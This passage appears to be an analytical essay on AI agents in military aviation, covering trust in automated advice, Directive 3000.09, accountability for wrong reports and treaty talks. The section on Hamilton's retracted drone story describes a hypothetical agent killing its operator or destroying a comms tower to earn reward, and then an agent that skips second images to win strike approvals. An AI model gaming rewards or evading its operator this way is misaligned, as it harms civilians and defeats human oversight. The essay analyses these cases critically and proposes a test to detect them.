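The most relevant military experiment suggests a smaller effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to classify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shapes of their wings and tails, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. A comparison group of 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university did the same task. The paper reports switching rates of 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians in one place, but 6.5 and 11.6 percent in another. In both cases, cadets switched roughly 60 percent as often as civilians.

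Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to misjudging automated advice, and suggest that their training may be a reason. But the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent right in practice rounds without advice. The civilians got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to switch answers when an adviser disagrees, so the cadets' lower switching rate may be due more to skill at recognizing aircraft than to better judgment about AI advice.

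The cadets barely distinguished between AI and human advice, switching 6.5 percent of the time with AI advice and 6.1 percent with human advice. The description of the adviser's testing made more difference. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and in 4.6 percent when told that it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were accurate. But the computer picked correct or incorrect advice at random for both kinds of adviser, so the description did not help the cadets judge whether the advice was right. A manufacturer's claim of extensive testing could influence a crew in the same way, even if it were no guide to the quality of the advice.

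People can also reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with a wrong one. Following the computer would have saved everyone aboard the airliner. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* calls rejecting good advice "disuse" and accepting bad advice "misuse".

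More reliable software doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because people check it less. Suppose an agent is right 80 percent of the time, and pilots who expect mistakes catch 80 percent of them. They then act on bad advice in 4 percent of cases. With an agent that is right 95 percent of the time, the pilots relax and catch only 30 percent of its mistakes, so they act on bad advice in 3.5 percent of cases. If jamming then cuts that agent's reliability to 70 percent and the pilots still catch only 30 percent of its mistakes, the figure rises to 21 percent. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a threshold of about 70 to 75 percent reliability, below which an aid may leave people worse off than no aid at all.

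How much the software does also affects how well people recover when it fails. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) found that people with less automation in a simulated air traffic control task resolved conflicts faster when the software missed them. An override depends on this kind of recovery. The effort an override takes probably matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if a correction took extra work. A cockpit override that requires going through three menus would therefore be a poor safeguard even if it responded instantly.

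### Supervision as extra work

An agent takes over some of a pilot's tasks, but the pilot then has to supervise it, which offsets some of the workload reduction that companies often promise. *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit* notes that monitoring increasingly complex automation can raise the mental demand on pilots. In the radar example, the pilot no longer has to point the radar but spends a quarter of their time supervising the agent.

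One proposal is for the aircraft to measure the pilot's workload and give the agent more authority when the pilot is overloaded, but the measurements may not be good enough for that. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* describes a study of 14 experienced F-16 pilots in a simulator. Their reported mental effort rose over the mission, but brain activity, heart rate and skin measurements together explained only 2.2 percent of the variation in reported workload. The study was small, its easy and hard conditions differed only modestly, and the pilots' own reports are an imperfect standard, but an agent shouldn't take over an aircraft because of a signal this weak.

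*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* warns that a system that abruptly takes control because it infers that the pilot is overloaded may surprise the pilot and make them less willing to rely on it later. But a system that always waits for a lengthy confirmation is of little use when a pilot loses consciousness. The framework recommends deciding in advance who has authority in each scenario, and training for it.

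### The drone that turned on its operator

The best-known story about an agent resisting human control comes from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied* quotes him as saying "We were training it in simulation" to find and target surface-to-air missiles. Hamilton said a human operator had the final say and sometimes told the drone not to attack, "but it got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator. When training then penalized killing the operator, the drone in his story destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

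The story spread widely before the Society added a correction on June 2, which Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reproduces. According to the notice, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. In a statement quoted in Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*, he told the Society, "We've never run that experiment," but he still called the result "a plausible outcome". The Air Force instead said his remarks "were taken out of context", according to Fox News' *Air Force pushes back on claim that military AI drone sim killed*. Hamilton's own explanation is more convincing, because "we were training it in simulation" doesn't describe a thought experiment in any context.

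The story is therefore no evidence that any agent has behaved this way. But its argument about reward is sound under certain conditions. Suppose a drone finds ten missile sites and earns 10 points for each one it destroys, but the operator forbids it to attack three of them. The drone earns 70 points if it obeys and 100 if it first kills the operator. A penalty for killing the operator removes this incentive only if it exceeds 30 points. Even then, the drone can still earn 100 points by destroying the tower, which carries no penalty.

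Training can produce this behavior only if the simulator includes an operator or a tower that the drone can attack, and the drone tries such an attack often enough to learn that it increases its reward. The air combat agents of Jung and colleagues trained without any operator to obey or attack. The drone must also be able to fire without permission. If the weapon physically can't fire until it receives the operator's signal, the drone gains nothing by killing the operator. In Hamilton's story, the drone was instructed to wait for the operator's approval, but nothing prevented it from firing without that approval.

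Designers could also give the drone points only for attacks that the operator approves. An obedient drone would still earn 70 points, and a drone without an operator would earn zero. This removes the reason to attack the operator but creates a reason to win approvals, which matters if the agent also controls the sensor. Suppose the operator forbids those three attacks because a second, closer image shows civilians near the launchers. If the agent skips the second image, the operator sees ten launchers and no civilians and approves all ten attacks, so the agent earns 100 points.

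An agent could learn this habit much more easily than it could learn to attack its operator. It only has to take fewer second images, which has no downside for the agent and saves radar time. Nobody would see it disobey, and the record would show a human approving every strike. To detect the habit, testers could have a fixed rule choose the images in half of the simulated missions and then compare how many approved strikes hit civilians in each half.

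## Rules and responsibility for what the agent decides

American policy on autonomous weapons relies heavily on human approval, but that approval is a weaker safeguard when an agent has chosen what the human sees. The main rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Such a weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

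The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". Its reviewers look for human judgment in both the planning and the execution of an attack, so a commander could presumably exercise it hours earlier, by choosing where and when to activate the weapon. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", and the 2023 version doesn't either.

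Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or aircraft against a sudden attack by shooting at equipment and not people. Systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt, which would probably cover an agent that jams radars, like the one Will Roper planned as ARTUµ's opponent. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

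The testing rules are stricter than any tests in the published studies of air combat agents. Tests must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The U-2 agent's opponent apparently did not learn, and the policies in BVR Sim faced an opponent that followed a fixed rule. After a weapon's first operational tests, its developers must also check that each later change has not degraded critical safety features. Lockheed Martin's practice of correcting an agent and sending it back to the X-62A within hours would be hard to reconcile with that requirement unless much of the checking were automatic. But the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests and experiments, so these demonstrations didn't need approval for fielding.

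Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to advise weapons developers, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

### An update due in September 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. On September 16, Defense News' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 directive as the policy. As of late November, there seems to be no public record of a new version, so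 the 2023 text is presumably still in force. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have updated the directive without releasing the new version.

Congress may also act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but the panel's approval doesn't make them law.

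NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine. The revision describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both statements can be true because the revision is about future systems.

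### Three agents under the definition

The table shows how the 2023 definitions apply to an agent that points a radar, one that directs a pilot and one that decides to fire. In two of these cases, the classification depends on the aircraft or on who picked the target.

| What the agent does | Status under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Points the radar of an unarmed U-2 | Outside the directive | No |
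| Points the radar of an armed fighter | Semi-autonomous, if a human selects the targets | No |
| Directs a pilot from a computer on the ground | Probably outside the directive | No |
| Decides when to fire at a target that a human selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Selects a target and fires | Autonomous | Yes, unless exempt |

The directive's current text excludes unarmed platforms, crewed or uncrewed, at any level of autonomy, so it would not cover ARTUµ's radar work on a U-2. It would cover the same work on an armed fighter, but it allows a semi-autonomous weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets as long as an operator still selects the targets.

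Selecting from a list is a weak form of control if the agent wrote the list. Suppose a wide radar scan shows 12 objects that might be launchers, and the agent has time to take close images of five. A commander with three missiles then picks three of those five. The commander has selected every target, as the directive requires, but the agent ruled out seven objects and the commander only two. If the most important launcher was among those seven, it was spared without a human making that decision.

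An agent that directs a pilot exposes a gap between the definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. If the agent orders a fighter pilot to attack the northern group of aircraft and the pilot fires, the weapon isn't autonomous, because it can't engage without the pilot. But it doesn't quite fit the semi-autonomous definition either, because the directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, and the agent did that. A lawyer could reply that the pilot selects the target by accepting the order, but that is reasonable only if the pilot has the time and information to refuse. Starsage, the program that briefed fighter pilots in 2025, is not known to have given such orders.

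The directive separates choosing a target from choosing when to fire, and it lists the "timing of when to fire" among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. In the 2024 test, a battle manager assigned targets to two L-29s, so with real missiles the jets would have been semi-autonomous weapons, even if the agents alone chose when to shoot. In BVR Sim, the learned policy also chooses only when to shoot, but ordinary program code picks the target. A real aircraft built that way would be an autonomous weapon, because the definition covers the whole system, not just the learned part.

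An operator can also select a group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, and let the agent choose among them, but "any fighter of this type" is too broad to count. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls for updating these definitions instead of replacing them.

### Sharkey's objections

Noel Sharkey, a spokesman for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, saw "a lot of red flags" in the U-2 test. He told Kahn that the Air Force had presented the test as reconnaissance, although the reconnaissance helped select targets for a missile strike. Letting software direct lethal action, he said, is only a small step from there.

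Accounts of the flight disagree about what the launchers were for, and none explains what anyone did with the locations that ARTUµ passed on. If someone used them for a strike, Sharkey was right that "reconnaissance" is too innocent a word. The step to lethal action is larger than he suggested, though, because the agent would need a connection to a weapon, a way to tell enemies from civilians (which the published firing agents lack) and, in most cases, a senior review. But his objection doesn't depend on that step, because an agent can strongly influence what a missile hits without controlling it, as the example of the 12 objects shows.

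Sharkey also objected to the Air Force's talk of moving at "machine speed", which he said makes human oversight meaningless. This objection applies less well to the U-2 test. If a radar image takes something like 20 seconds, a person can follow the agent's choices. The pilot had no veto because the designers left it out, not because the agent was too fast. The objection applies much better to an agent like the one in BVR Sim, which decides whether to fire every 0.4 seconds.

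Speed can also make human approval a weaker check, even when the human formally has the last word. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional commission in September 2026 that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, according to Defense News.

Sharkey also saw the missing override as a sign that the U.S. military was moving toward aircraft that select and attack targets on their own. Roper had written that the Air Force wasn't ready for that because enemies could trick AI too easily, and that human pilots gave extra assurance. His reasoning supports waiting but doesn't rule out such aircraft later. The 2026 targeting doctrine says future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Sharkey seems to have been more accurate about where policy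 was heading than about the U-2 agent.

### The case for delegation

Roper's main argument was that the military must embrace AI "to maintain the battlefield decision advantage". An agent that divides a radar's time better than people do would provide such an advantage, but the flight is not evidence for his argument because the Air Force published no score for ARTUµ or comparison with the usual operators.

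Hawk Carlisle, a retired general who once ran Air Combat Command, told Breaking Defense that such agents make the person in the loop "that much more effective". On a U-2, however, a ground station normally controls the radar, so the agent may have relieved people on the ground more than the pilot. Carlisle also said the real question was where a person needs to be in the loop. Richard Aboulafia, an aviation analyst, told Breaking Defense that AI could improve targeting in full-scale wars but was of very limited use in the counterinsurgency and patrol missions that had occupied American forces for two decades.

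Roper's point about human assurance is weak for this flight. If ARTUµ had mistaken a decoy for a launcher, Vudu would have received the decoy's location and had no control for ordering another look. Analysts on the ground might have caught the mistake, but no account records whether they checked the agent's reports.

Jamming is a better argument for putting an agent aboard. The ground station sends its commands over a data link, and if an enemy jams the link, the radar loses its usual operators. A pilot in a pressure suit who is busy flying can't easily replace them. It makes sense for an agent to run the radar in that situation, and the Air Force could keep the ground station in charge whenever the link works. This argument supports letting an agent control a sensor, with limits on everything else and the pilot's override still in place.

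### Who answers for a wrong report

If an agent like ARTUµ reports a grain truck as a launcher, and a commander orders a missile strike that kills the driver, at least four people contributed to the death.

The reward designer decided how sure the agent had to be. Say a correct report earns 1 point, failing to report a real launcher costs 1, and a false report costs *F*. If the agent gives an object probability *p* of being a launcher, reporting it pays when

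$$p-(1-p)F>-p,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{F}{2+F}$$

With a false-report penalty of *F* = 18, the agent reports only objects it considers more than 90 percent likely to be launchers. With *F* = 2 the threshold is 50 percent, and with *F* = 0 the agent scores best by reporting anything that has any chance of being a launcher. Roper's description of ARTUµ's scoring mentions targets found, targets missed and aircraft lost, but not false reports. He may have left that detail out, but if there was no such penalty, the agent had no incentive to avoid reporting trucks as launchers.

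The tester may have certified the agent under conditions that made it look more accurate than it would be elsewhere. Suppose an agent reports 90 percent of launchers and mistakes 5 percent of trucks for launchers. On a test range with 50 of each, it makes 45 correct reports and 2.5 false ones on average, so 95 percent of its reports are right. In a farming valley with 5 launchers and 200 trucks, the same agent makes 4.5 correct reports and 10 false ones on average, so only 31 percent are right. A tester who wrote "95 percent accurate" without describing the range would have misled everyone who relied on that figure.

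The commander gave the order and has the clearest legal duty. International humanitarian law, as summarized in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026), requires parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Asking for a second image or another source before striking would often be feasible. A commander who knew the valley was full of trucks and still relied on a figure from an empty test range would be hard to excuse.

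The U-2's pilot would bear the least responsibility if they only relayed a location and had no way to check it. They would bear more if the display showed the image and they noticed a truck but didn't report it. The same applies to whoever launched the missile.

According to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), the UN's position is that states and the people involved stay responsible because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This rules out blaming the agent but doesn't settle how to divide the blame among the people. A war crime generally requires intent or something close to it, so people who each made an honest mistake might all escape criminal punishment, while their state might still be liable.

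American policy is vague about the designer's responsibility. Directive 3000.09 requires people who authorize, direct or operate a weapon to act with appropriate care. It also repeats a principle that Defense Department personnel remain responsible for developing AI, but the Booz Allen staff who modified ARTUµ's algorithm were contractors. The accountability clause in the 2026 presidential memorandum covers privacy, free speech and civil liberties, not mistaken targets.

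### What an investigator would need

| Person | What to find out | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Reward designer | Whether training made false reports cheap | Reward values, discount factor, simulator version |
| Tester | Whether the tests resembled the mission | Numbers of trucks and decoys, false reports, software changes since the last test |
| Commander | Whether there was time and reason to doubt the report | Images and other intelligence on display, time between report and order |
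| Pilot | Whether the pilot could have noticed or stopped the error | Cockpit display, messages, settings of the agent's access to each subsystem |

The investigator would also need the raw radar data and a log of every place the radar scanned. Without the log, nobody could tell whether the agent skipped a second image that would have shown the truck clearly.

Replaying the decision requires the exact version of the agent that flew. For a program like MuZero, it may also require a record of its search and any random numbers it used. Even a perfect replay would show only what the agent did and which alternatives it rated lower. MuZero's hidden state has no labels, so the replay might not show why the agent took the truck for a launcher. Joseph Chapa, a military ethicist, warned the congressional commission that complex AI systems can make it hard to reconstruct how a recommendation came about.

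An agent that keeps learning in flight would be even harder to investigate, because its behavior could change between the last test and the strike. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* argues that certifying such a weapon may mean little once it meets conditions its testers never tried, and that an enemy could corrupt what it learns. ARTUµ and the agents on the X-62A apparently learned only on the ground, so an investigator could at least test a copy of the agent that flew.

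Some rules support better record-keeping. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit. Since September 2026, Pentagon teams that write software with AI have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That rule covers writing code, not an agent's decisions in flight, but a similar rule for agents would supply much of what the table lists.

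Practice may lag behind the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines. In a survey published in October 2026, the U.S. Government Accountability Office questioned officials on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, covering ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. Investigators are also in short supply. An inspector general's review in May found that the Pentagon's program for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform.

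### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined it to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The United States hasn't joined, but its Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews. Autonomous weapons that need senior approval get a preliminary review before formal development and a complete one before fielding.

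A radar agent on an unarmed aircraft needs neither under the directive. Article 36 might apply more widely, because "means or method of warfare" is a broader phrase than "weapon system". A state could reasonably decide that software that determines which objects become targets is part of its method of attack. It could also decide that a radar is only a sensor and falls outside Article 36.

Recent American policy leans toward lighter reviews for sensors. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of September 28, 2026, which says that lawyers should finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and that systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, will avoid extensive review. Lighter review is sensible for a microphone that listens for propellers, but it would be a poor model for an agent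 whose reports go straight onto a target list.

### The Geneva talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2020, Kahn reported that the United States, Britain, China and Russia opposed a ban. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a few objections can block a new protocol.

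On September 4, 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a final report that contained "elements for an instrument" but left open whether the instrument would be binding, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted the convention's November review conference to give negotiators one year to write a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

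The conference ran from November 16 into the early hours of November 21 and agreed to less. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity, noting that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia drew out the talks to prevent stricter limits and that the United States did not support binding rules.

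Even the treaty that campaigners want might not cover an agent like ARTUµ, because the talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. Prompt Media discusses Lavender and The Gospel, programs that the Israeli military has used to identify suspected targets in Gaza. It treats them as support for human decisions and warns against automatically equating them with autonomous weapons. By that distinction, a radar agent that supplies a target list would also count as decision support.

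### DeepMind and its published algorithm

Kahn reported that DeepMind, which had no part in creating ARTUµ, had said it wouldn't work on offensive military applications. DeepMind and its founders had signed a pledge against developing lethal autonomous weapons, along with more than 240 other organizations and over 3,000 people. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had also signed an open letter calling for a UN ban. DeepMind declined to comment on the experiment.

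The pledge restricted only what DeepMind itself built. Once MuZero was public, Booz Allen could adapt it without a license from DeepMind. The pledge might not have barred DeepMind from the project either, since an agent that only points a radar isn't a lethal autonomous weapon in the usual sense.

In February 2025, Google revised its AI principles and dropped a 2018 commitment not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis co-wrote the post presenting the new principles. The change affected what Google's own staff might build or sell, but not MuZero, which the Air Force had been able to use while the commitment was in place.

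A developer can keep more control by not publishing. DeepMind said a team reviewed its research proposals for possible harm. But MuZero was a general method that had learned board games and Atari, and a reviewer could hardly have guessed that it would run a spy plane's radar within about a year. Withholding research can also draw criticism, as it did when OpenAI tried to restrict access to its language model GPT-2 and other researchers accused it of alarmism or a publicity stunt.

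A company that runs its model on its own servers can set conditions and cut off customers who break them. The 2026 presidential memorandum is meant to remove that option for national security work. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, to the extent the law allows. Crowell & Moring read this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.
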